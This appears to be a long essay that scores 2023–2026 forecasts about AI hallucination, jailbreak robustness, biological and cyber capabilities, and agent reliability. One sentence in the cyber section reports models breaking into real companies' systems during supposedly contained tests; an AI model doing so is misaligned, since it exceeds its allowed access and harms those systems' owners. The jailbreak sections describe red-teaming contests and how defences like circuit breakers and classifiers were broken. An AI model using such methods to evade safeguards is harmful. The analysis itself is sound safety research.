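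Gordon Crovitz, who co-runs NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, predicted that models would "begin to stop" making things up in 2024 because AI companies wanted to sell to customers who insist on accuracy. NewsGuard's tests in 2023 had found that ChatGPT and Google's Bard repeated false news claims between 80% and 98% of the time. Crovitz's prediction cannot be scored, since almost any improvement would count as a beginning. Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (April 2024) reported a claim by the former Google researcher Raza Habib that is hard to score for a similar reason, since a problem can be solvable without anyone having solved it.

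### The sceptics on hallucination

The article that reported Altman's forecast also quoted Emily Bender, one of the two linguists who made the octopus argument. "This isn't fixable," she said, and blamed a mismatch between the technology and the uses companies proposed for it.

In slides for a talk at Harvard, Yann LeCun (2024) wrote that auto-regressive language models, which produce text one token at a time, "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (bitdribble, 2023) reports that he said the same thing there in May 2023, and PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated it in New York in September 2025. His main reason was that small errors compound over a long answer. He was more careful in social media posts reproduced on a Japanese page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* (roughly, "auto-regressive LLMs always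 err"), where he accepted that training could make errors rarer and denied only that it could eliminate them.

Marcus made a narrower claim in September 2023. GZERO Media's *Can we trust AI to tell the truth* (2023) quotes his prediction that GPT-5 would continue to hallucinate "if it's just a bigger version trained on more data", and that GPT-6 would too.

### What a hallucination rate measures

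Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, launched a benchmark called AA-Omniscience in November 2025. It asks difficult factual questions about business, law, health, software and other subjects, and a model may decline to answer. The current version has 3,000 questions, none of them multiple-choice, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines the hallucination rate as

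H = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

The denominator excludes questions the model answered correctly, so the rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining on the remaining questions. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 10 ÷ 40, or 25%, although it gave false answers to only 10% of all the questions.

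In autumn 2026, hallucination rates varied widely among the leading models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 11%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both run at maximum effort, had rates of 50% and 59% respectively, according to Artificial Analysis's posts "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1..." (October 2026) for Claude and "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (November 2026) for GPT.

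The firm also publishes a net score, the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones per 100 questions. Together with the rate, this score shows how many false answers a user would see. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54. If it gets c questions right and w wrong, then c − w = 54 and w = 0.11 × (100 − c), which gives about 59 right and 5 wrong. The same calculation for Opus 5.5, with a net score of 48, gives about 65 right and 17 wrong. Opus answers more questions correctly, but it also gives nearly four times as many false answers.

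A low hallucination rate does not prove that a model is knowledgeable, since a program that declined every question would score 0%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* shows that in September 2026 a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on an earlier version of the benchmark, at 1%.

Even so, the best models have improved. When the benchmark launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that their net scores were only slightly above zero, so they were about as likely to give a wrong answer as a right one. Eleven months later, the best score was 54, on a version from which the firm had removed the questions that had become too easy. Hallucination rates have also fallen, though unevenly. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* gives rates of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025. Artificial Analysis (2026)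 reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's own test gives very different hallucination rates for those last two models. When the company announced GPT-6 Astra, it first gave the model's rate as 4.2%, then changed it to 2% within hours. It also lowered Sol's rate from 12.2% to 9.4%. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the fixes gave its best estimate of the models' performance. Sol's rate is therefore 92% on one test and 9.4% on another. Any prediction about hallucination rates has to specify a test, which none of the predictions from 2023 did.

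### Why models still guess

In September 2025 OpenAI published *Why language models hallucinate*, which attributed hallucinations partly to next-word prediction. Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but nobody can work out an obscure person's birthday from patterns in other text. OpenAI attributed the rest of the problem to how developers test models. Most benchmarks count only correct answers, so a guess can gain a point but never lose one.

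Suppose a model has a probability p of guessing correctly. On an ordinary benchmark, a guess earns p points on average and admitting ignorance earns nothing, so guessing raises the expected score whenever p is above zero. If a wrong answer loses a point, as in the AA-Omniscience net score, a guess earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, which is positive only when the model is more likely than not to be right.

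OpenAI compared two of its smaller models on a set of factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. A small version of GPT-5 got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. By Artificial Analysis's formula, their hallucination rates would be about 99% and 33%, yet a leaderboard that ranks models by correct answers would put o4-mini first. OpenAI argued that adding a few tests of honesty would not help much while the main leaderboards still rewarded lucky guesses. Artificial Analysis has since added the hallucination rate to its main index, at half the weight of accuracy.

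This explanation counts against the view that hallucination is built into the design. The leading models of autumn 2026 were all built with broadly similar methods, but their hallucination rates ranged from 4% to 59%, probably because their developers chose to reward different behavior. Sutskever was right that further training can teach a model to admit ignorance, but wrong to expect the human feedback of 2023 to do it completely.

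### Verdicts on hallucination

Sutskever's forecast was wrong, because "pretty soon" can't fairly be read as extending to the end of 2026. But he claimed only "quite a high chance", so the miss is weak evidence about his calibration.

Altman's deadline passed in June 2025. His prediction that hallucinations would be in a much better place by then cannot be scored, because he named no measure. He was wrong that people would have stopped talking about them, since OpenAI published its explanation of hallucinations three months later. That November, traders in the prediction market *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025* gave an 8% chance that they would be fixed by the end of the year.

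Suleyman's claim, in its ordinary sense, was wrong even if "by 2025" meant the end of that year. With the 20% allowance that Marcus reported, the claim can't be judged, because Suleyman didn't say which questions he meant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had hallucination rates far above 20% on AA-Omniscience, but models made many fewer mistakes on easier questions.

Marcus was right that both GPT-5 and GPT-6 would still hallucinate. His prediction strictly covered only models that were just bigger versions of GPT-4, and OpenAI had also trained these two to reason. But models without that extra training would probably not have hallucinated less.

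LeCun's and Bender's claims are still open because neither gave a date. LeCun's careful version is that training can't remove every error, and disproving it would require a model that makes no errors, a standard human experts don't meet either. The version that matters to users is that these models can't become dependable sources of facts. Five wrong answers per 100 hard questions on AA-Omniscience is substantial evidence against that version, particularly because the benchmark tests recall and a model that can look things up should do better.

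### Dalrymple and the circuit breakers

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across a range of forbidden requests. An attacker looking for help with a weapon needs many accurate answers, so a universal jailbreak is much more dangerous than a trick that produces one offensive sentence.

In June 2024 David Dalrymple, who posts as "davidad", wrote on Twitter that he expected jailbreaks to be solved by the end of that year. Dalrymple is a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public body that funds ambitious research. He said that a new paper by Andy Zou and colleagues, which described a defence called circuit breakers, had made him willing to say so publicly.

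Ordinary safety training teaches a model to recognise and refuse harmful requests, so it can fail when a request doesn't look like the ones in training. Circuit breakers target the answer. However somebody words the request, a model that is about to write dangerous instructions has to represent them in its internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Researchers collect examples of harmful text and ordinary text and record the original model's activations, h₀, on both. They then train a copy of the model, with activations h, to make this sum as small as possible:

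a × max(0, cos(h, h₀)) on harmful text + b × ‖h − h₀‖ on ordinary text.

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes the model's state away from the one that used to lead to harmful text, and the model breaks off or writes nonsense. The second term keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary text unchanged, and a and b weight the two terms. The method is attractive because defenders don't have to foresee each attack.

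John David Pressman, an AI writer, opened a play-money market on Dalrymple's forecast, *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle* (Pressman, 2024). Jailbreaks would count as "solved" if it was reasonably certain that a company could offer a model with dangerous capabilities online without users being able to elicit them, even if no company had deployed the solution. The market would resolve to "yes" if three people whom Pressman judged to be of Dalrymple's standing publicly said that jailbreaks had been solved in principle, so it was partly a bet on expert opinion. Pressman listed himself as a possible judge, and both he and Dalrymple held "yes" shares. When a trader pointed this out, Pressman offered to sell his shares and promised to write a full public explanation if his own endorsement ever counted.

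Dan Hendrycks, lead author of the MATH benchmark and a co-author of the circuit breakers paper, wrote in the comments that robustness to a single message looked promising, "which leaves getting multi-turn robustness by the year's end" (robustness over a whole conversation). In September he posted that three models remained unbroken in a contest with about 500 registered participants, and that all three used circuit breakers and related techniques. Somebody replied that these models also refused to explain how to grow roses. Other traders said a defence shouldn't count if it made the model useless.

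*Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI* (Zou and Hausenloy, 2025) reports that two of the 25 models were still unbroken at the end of the contest. A model counted as broken once a participant had got every target behaviour from it. The organisers hid the models' names during the contest, but both unbroken models came from Gray Swan, the security company that ran it, which Zou co-founded. The result is still good evidence that circuit breakers make attacks harder, but weaker evidence that a company could use them in a product people would want.

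On 17 December 2024 the market price was 4%. Dalrymple's prediction was wrong, and attackers broke another leading defence less than two months after his deadline.

### A decade of failed defences

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher known for breaking other people's defences, had good reason to expect this. He had spent years working on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Willison (2024) quotes his warning to language model researchers that the field had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and had made "very very very limited progress on this one small problem". Carlini told them their problem was harder and they might have less time. The forecasters in Jacob Steinhardt's 2021 contest had also been too optimistic about altered images.

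*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr, February 2025) compares jailbreaks with the older problem of images altered to fool a classifier. Researchers could define the image problem exactly: the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 parts in 255, and succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label. They could also search for the worst case automatically and, for some defences, prove a guarantee. Jailbreaks have no agreed limit on what the attacker may write and no formal definition of a harmful answer. People also still find better attacks than automated searches do, so a defence that passes an automated test may fail against a determined person.

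Measuring success is also harder. Researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that judge can make mistakes or be fooled. If a defence relies on a filter similar to the judge, both miss the same harmful answers and the defence gets a nearly perfect score. Rando and colleagues find it unsurprising that the first evaluations of some defences overestimated their strength. Such an overestimate is probably the best explanation of Dalrymple's mistake, because he publicly changed his mind within days of a defence's first results, before outsiders had spent much time attacking it.

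One commenter on Pressman's market argued that language models looked much easier to make robust than image classifiers. So far, defences for language models have improved faster than Carlini's history would suggest, but none has held. Rando and colleagues also warned that another decade of work "may fail to produce meaningful progress". That decade runs until 2035, and the word "may" makes the claim hard to refute even then.

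### Whether smarter models resist jailbreaks

Some researchers hoped that jailbreaks would disappear by themselves as models became smarter. Xander Davies leads work on jailbreaks at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk he gave after GPT-5's release, he says that when he entered the field, people thought smarter models might understand their situation well enough that nobody could talk them into giving harmful help. He says the institute has not yet seen evidence that this is the main reason models have become harder to jailbreak. In a contest the institute ran with Gray Swan, models that scored higher on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, were somewhat harder to jailbreak, but the differences were small.

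Controlled experiments by FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, support the same conclusion. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale*, from July 2024, describes tests on Pythia, a family of models that differ in size but learned from the same data in the same way. The researchers trained them to classify text, such as separating spam from ordinary email, then ran automated attacks to make them misclassify it. Bigger models tended to resist the attacks better, but the effect was weak and noisy. Chance differences in training could affect robustness more than doubling a model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase.

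*Will Scaling Solve Robustness* (Gleave, 2024) reports that on spam, one of the more favourable cases, the attackers' success rate fell from about 90% to about 10% as the models grew roughly a thousandfold. That is an 81-fold drop in the odds of a successful attack, or about 4.3-fold for each tenfold increase in size. If that trend continued, cutting the success rate from 10% to 0.1% would take a model about 1,600 times larger again. On other tasks, size made hardly any difference.

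Training the models on examples of attacks worked much better, and here size did help. On one task, a stronger version of an attack used in training succeeded less than 20% of the time against larger models, while its success rate against smaller ones levelled off at around 50%. Doubling this training could double the computing power an attacker needed, but the defender was already using orders of magnitude more. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, also suspected that some jailbreaks might work better on more capable models.

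These were small models doing simple tasks, so the numbers don't carry over directly to Claude or ChatGPT. Results for leading models are harder to interpret because developers improve abilities and safeguards together. Zou and Hausenloy report that the original GPT-4 scored 37% for safety on a set of known jailbreaks, while o1-mini and o3-mini scored about 72%. The increase may have come from better reasoning, better safety training, or both.

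The belief that understanding would be enough to make models secure was wrong about the models of 2024 and 2025. Its supporters set no date, so it could still prove right about later models, but they can't name any model that became secure this way.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic tried to block jailbreaks with Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen what a user sends and what the main model writes back. The company trains them from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which it can update when a new danger appears. In automated tests, they reduced the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

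Even at a 4.4% success rate, a determined attacker can still succeed, because repeated attempts help an attacker just as they help a model looking for a proof. If attempts were independent, 16 of them would give about an even chance of at least one success, though a company can ban an account that keeps trying.

Anthropic also reported that 183 participants spent over 3,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak for ten forbidden questions in an early version, and that none succeeded. But this prototype refused many harmless requests and needed about 20% more computing power. Anthropic reduced both problems and, in February 2025, put a later version online for a week as a public challenge with eight levels. Zou and Hausenloy report that after five days four participants had passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

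The two results are consistent with each other. If skilled attackers found one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours on average, they would still have a 5% chance, e^(−3), of finding none in 3,000 hours. The first trial therefore couldn't rule out a defence that fails after about 1,000 hours of work. A public challenge with many more people was quite likely to produce a success, even if the second version was just as strong. People who took the first result as proof that Anthropic had solved the problem concluded more than it showed. Anthropic said only that the classifiers could help reduce the risk, especially in combination with other methods.

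### The rising cost of an attack

The UK AI Security Institute uses the time its experts take to break a model as a rough measure of the model's safeguards. Davies compares two models released six months apart. The first took about 10 minutes to break and the second more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. He says he would have been very happy to hear a forecast of this result six months earlier. He also says the institute had broken every model it had tried.

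The results behind the average varied widely by type of request and by model. For one model, the team needed about five hours to get forbidden biological help but about 10 minutes to get other kinds of harmful content, because the developer had concentrated its effort on biology. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. People on social media can therefore show a new model producing harmful content within hours of a company's report that its safeguards are strong, and both can be correct because they are usually talking about different requests.

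Progress has been much slower for models whose weights anyone can download, because an attacker can modify the model to remove its safeguards. Zou and Hausenloy think making such models as secure as closed ones "may be fundamentally impossible". Anyone claiming that jailbreaks have been solved would therefore have to specify whether the claim includes these models. Pressman's definition excluded them, because it covered only models that a company runs on its own computers.

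### "Never solvable"

Most of these optimistic predictions were wrong, but that doesn't show that the problems can never be solved. LeCun claimed on a slide that language models could not be made non-toxic, and Zou and Hausenloy wrote that perfect robustness "might prove impossible". Neither statement has a deadline, so it is too early to say whether either is right.

If "solved" means that no input will ever get past the safeguards, the sceptics will probably turn out to be right, but few security systems meet that standard. Davies gives a more useful forecast. He expects attackers to develop increasingly sophisticated methods as defences improve, and says that the field is "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries. A defence that made attacks too much work for almost everyone would still be very valuable, and the increase from 10 minutes to seven hours is a step towards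 it.

A company could prove the sceptics wrong on that practical standard, but it would take a lot of testing. By the same arithmetic as for Anthropic's trial, testers would have to spend about 30,000 hours of skilled work without finding a universal jailbreak to be 95% confident that finding one takes at least 10,000 such hours on average. The model they tested would still have to answer harmless questions, and they would have to repeat much of the work whenever somebody invented a new kind of attack.

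## 2023 to 2026: forecasts of biological and cyber capabilities

How much a successful jailbreak matters depends on what the model can then help someone do. Developers worry most about biological weapons and attacks on computer systems, and forecasters have made unusually precise numerical predictions about both. They mostly underestimated how well models would do on tests. But in a large trial in a real laboratory, models helped beginners much less than forecasters had expected.

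### Amodei's testimony

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee about a six-month study by Anthropic and a group of biosecurity experts of whether language models could help somebody misuse biology. They had found that models could supply, though "incompletely and unreliably", some of the knowledge needed for a biological weapon that isn't in textbooks or on Google. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) warned of "a substantial risk" that the models of two to three years later could "fill in all the missing pieces" unless developers added suitable safeguards. His spoken version, as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, doesn't include that condition. The written version is fairer to score, and because it includes the condition, a model's refusal to help doesn't count against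 him.

Amodei called his forecast a straightforward extrapolation. By his account, the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Together, these rates give growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or 32 to 8,000 times over two to three years. Even an exact figure wouldn't show how many of the missing steps a model could supply, so the forecast about biology rested on judgement as well as on the trend.

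His forecast covered July 2025 to July 2026, but its verdict is "cannot be scored" because he didn't say how large a risk counts as substantial. He offered senators the details of Anthropic's findings only in private, so outsiders can't check which pieces were still missing.

### What Anthropic's stricter protections established

In May 2025, two months before Amodei's window opened, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Constitutional Classifiers screened conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls protected the model's weights from theft. One control limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems. Because the weights are a very large file, the limit would slow down a thief copying them and give the company more time to notice.

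Anthropic said at the time that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed these protections. Its policy required them for any model that had reached a danger threshold or that the company could not yet show to be far enough below it. It had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company prepared early because it thought its next models were increasingly likely to reach the threshold.

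The decision therefore showed that Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out the danger, but not that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, let alone that it could supply every missing step towards a weapon. It also wasn't independent support for Amodei's forecast, since he ran the company that made the decision.

Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, had expected models to reach ASL-3 sooner. On the forum Hacker News he wrote that ASL-3 was "somewhat likely within the next 6-9 months" and added, "Maybe 50% odds, by my guess." The Manifold prediction market *Will any LLM released by EOY 2024 be dangerously ASL-3* quotes his comment without a date, but the comment was there by 30 November 2024. If he wrote it that month, the nine months ran to August 2025 and included the Opus 4 decision, though that decision was only a precaution. If he wrote it that spring, the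 nine months ended without an ASL-3 model. The market, which covered models released by the end of 2024, resolved to "no".

The level was also loosely defined. Anthropic's 2023 definition covered models that either substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines or textbooks, or had "low-level autonomous capabilities". A model could therefore have qualified without knowing any biology. The verdict on Clinton's estimate is "cannot be scored".

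Anthropic was more definite about Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. In the system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, it wrote that it had determined ASL-3 safeguards "were appropriate". The creator of another Manifold market found Anthropic's system cards fairly confusing but thought Opus 4.5 qualified much more clearly than earlier models.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

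In April 2025, SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, and the Center for AI Safety published a benchmark called the Virology Capabilities Test. It measures whether someone can work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure and how to fix it. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) reports that 57 virologists helped write the test's 322 questions, many of which include images. They based many questions on obscure problems from their own experiments and tried to make the answers hard to find online.

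Virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions from their own specialities that they had not written or reviewed. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. On the questions each expert answered, GPT-4o outscored 53% of the experts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 75%, o1 89% and o3 95%.

The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge, not laboratory skill. Developers also don't always use the same questions. The version used in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has 279 questions, but the report gives results for only the 107 without images and warns against treating these results as scores on the whole benchmark.

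### Forecasts of epidemic risk

Before anyone had published these scores, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters what such a result would mean for the risk of an epidemic. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for 2028, and at 1.5% if a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the test.

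When SecureBio and the institute made this comparison, o3 had already matched the best team. According to the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent had expected this only after 2030, which was wrong by at least five years. Some of the error came from misjudging existing models, because GPT-4o could probably already outscore the average virologist when the respondents answered. They couldn't have looked this up, since nobody had published the comparison.

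By the experts' own estimates, o3's result should have raised the annual risk about fivefold, but later forecasts don't show such a rise. When the institute surveyed 77 forecasters a few months after the result, the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The two groups differed, so the comparison is rough. The gap may also arise because people who answer a hypothetical question imagine that much else has changed too. Someone who expects a result in ten years will take its early arrival as a sign that AI in general is advancing very quickly, and will raise their risk estimate further.

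The experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, they put the annual risk at 1.25%. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also defended their models against jailbreaks and the law required firms that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Such a large reduction depends on jailbreak defences that work against determined attackers.

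An AI Frontiers article claimed that publicly available models with a virologist's skills increase biological risk "by orders of magnitude". This is a bolder claim than the experts' fivefold increase, which is less than one order of magnitude. The article argued that only a few hundred people had trained in the top virology programmes, while hundreds of millions can use a language model. The argument holds only if a person who consults the model gains much of the virologist's practical ability.

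### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, tested that assumption in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that isn't known to cause disease.

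The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and the list of available materials included some that the tasks didn't require.

Five of the 76 people without AI completed all three core tasks, and so did four of the 77 with it. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked 30 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these medians:

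| | Completed core tasks without AI | Completed core tasks with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial strongly refutes the forecast that 27% of people with AI would finish. If each of the 77 people with AI had had a 27% chance, the probability of four or fewer successes would have been about one in a million. The trial is much weaker evidence about how much AI helps, because so few people in either group finished. The results are compatible with anything from a 76% reduction in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase, and the forecasters' medians imply a 2.25-fold increase, which is within that range.

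Virologists did worst and superforecasters best, though the samples were small and the differences could be chance. The virologists' forecasts amounted to a one-third increase in the success rate from AI, and the superforecasters' to a doubling. Hong and colleagues later pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated an increase of about 1.4-fold for a typical task, close to the virologists' forecast, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The virologists' main mistake was therefore to overestimate how easily a beginner can do laboratory work, with or without AI, and they may have done so because they had forgotten how long it took them to learn.

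The trial's designers were even more optimistic than the median forecaster. They chose the number of participants on the assumption that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it.

AI did help with some of the work. About 69% of the people with AI grew the cells successfully, compared with 55% of those without it, and they did so about six days sooner on average. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of people reached the step with AI than without it. But finishing required success at every core task, and growing cells was the easiest, so help with it made little difference to how many people finished.

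### Why high scores gave so little practical help

The experts underestimated how well a model would do on tests and overestimated what a beginner could do with its help. Both errors were possible because the tests and the trial measured different things. A benchmark question contains the relevant facts in the right technical language, and the model has to answer it once. A beginner has to notice a problem, describe it to the model, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one by hand.

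Hong and colleagues found signs of this difficulty. Around 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image to a model, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Some laboratory skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, may be easier to learn from a video than from text. Biologists call this kind of know-how tacit knowledge, and many have hoped that beginners would be unable to make weapons without it.

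Tacit knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though, because the models also gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and their colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND read the participants' conversations and notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026). They concentrated on the DNA task, in which participants first had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17. A model should have been able to help with this choice, because it requires only a computer.

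The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had requested several. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people used in their last attempt, only 29 had both the right pieces and a suitable method. Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29, so the hands-on part was probably less of an obstacle than it had seemed. SecureBio has some interest in this conclusion, since it helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, but the notebooks are good evidence.

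Another study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), supports the distinction between knowledge and practical skill. Beginners scored 5% on the Virology Capabilities Test with the internet alone and 28% with language models, above the virologists' average of about 22%. The models therefore helped beginners give expert-level answers on a computer, but that was not enough to make them competent in a laboratory.

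Even careful writers sometimes confuse models' test scores with "uplift", the practical help that models give. Epoch AI cited a study from earlier in 2025, apparently the Forecasting Research Institute's, as evidence that experts had drastically underestimated uplift, but the experts had underestimated a test score. They overestimated how much models would help in the only large laboratory trial of uplift.

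### Newer evidence

The trial tested the models of mid-2025, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found. Better advice could have raised the number of people who completed the DNA task from 12 to about 25, assuming that the 31 people who chose the wrong pieces or method had chosen correctly and that 41% of them had then succeeded. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose badly may also have been less skilled with their hands.

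Forecasters expect much less improvement. After learning the results, they predicted that 7% of people with AI would finish the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. Both forecasts are still open, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with newer models yet. The forecasters may have overcorrected. They had just seen AI give no measurable advantage, but the same result also showed that one piece of bad advice could stop a participant from finishing.

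Their estimates of epidemic risk changed less. Of the 65 people who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said that a future trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it would raise their estimate to 0.7%.

Most of the newer tests still measure models or written plans. Anthropic reported in 2026 that biologists with doctorates wrote much better plans in a simulated scenario with a model's help, though none of the plans was fully workable. In November OpenAI introduced a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. The company explained that existing tests use images chosen for scientific papers, while real experiments often produce blurred or conflicting results. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes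 a test in which the model had to plan and run a laboratory workflow in simulation, using harmless organisms.

These tests are closer to real work than a question about a failed experiment, but they can't replace another trial with people. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their colleagues at SecureBio, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so governments shouldn't rely on inexperience for protection. The trial gives this argument some support, since more than half of the beginners without AI learned to grow human cells within eight weeks, a task Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But only nine of the 153 participants completed all the core tasks, and the trial supplied the laboratory and the materials.

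### Cyber capabilities and OpenAI's risk levels

The survey that produced the accurate FrontierMath forecast also covered Cybench, a benchmark of tasks from professional hacking competitions. A model has to find and exploit a weakness in a program without being told the steps. The best model had solved 35% of the tasks when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%, and the actual score was 82%. The median forecast implied that the ratio of solved to failed tasks would roughly triple, but it rose more than eightfold.

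Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents gave and found two likely causes. Some respondents had assumed that the tasks were hard and had not extended the existing trend in scores. Others expected developers to avoid publishing high scores because they thought evidence that a model could hack would attract scrutiny. This second group misjudged how companies would behave, and could have done so while judging the technology correctly.

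The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels during 2025. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the level for models acting autonomously would do the same, and both rose. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, and it also rose. OpenAI dropped its fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score that question. The average Brier score over the other three questions is 0.26, about the same as for someone who always said 50%.

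The forecasting error on weapons is harder to interpret than the one on Cybench. OpenAI's "high" level covered models that could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or give meaningful help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field. Many respondents doubted that models would do either. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 met the condition about people with basic training. But a change in risk level, like Anthropic's decision on Opus 4, shows what a company concluded about its model. The Active Site trial is also a reason for caution about how much practical help the models of that summer gave.

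Test scores are probably a better guide to practical danger in cybersecurity than in biology, because a model with the right tools can carry out a cyberattack itself, without a person having to learn to grow cells or judge whether the model's advice is sound. Still, real systems have defenders and unexpected features that competition tasks lack. In April 2025, AI Frontiers predicted that models would "in all likelihood" reach expert level in cyber skills with dangerous uses "soon". By late 2026, models had helped researchers find serious flaws in widely used software, and some had broken into real companies' systems during tests that were supposed to be contained. The prediction had no deadline, but it was right on any ordinary reading of "soon".

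## 2023 to 2026: claims about how much agents could do alone

An agent that fixes a bug or plans a trip has to get many steps right in a row, usually with nobody checking them. Some researchers argued that mistakes would accumulate and ruin any long task. Several company leaders expected agents to do much of people's work, or write nearly all software, by the end of 2025. Agents have since become much better at long tasks whose results a program can check, though mostly later than those leaders predicted, and they still do badly at work that depends on judgement.

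### LeCun's argument that errors compound

Yann LeCun put the case against long tasks into one formula. He pictured all the answers a language model could write, token by token, as a branching tree in which only some branches are correct. Suppose each new token has a probability e of leaving the correct branches, and the model can never get back. The first token is right with probability 1 − e, the first two with probability (1 − e)(1 − e), and a whole answer of n tokens with probability

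P = (1 − e)ⁿ.

The formula also applies to an agent if n counts its steps. If e, the chance of an error at each step, is 1%, the agent completes 10 steps about 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun (2024) called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" in his March slides, *Objective-Driven AI*. In a May 2023 talk, he had predicted that these models would have a very short shelf life. The notes bitdribble took on that talk mention five years, so the forecast is open until 2028.

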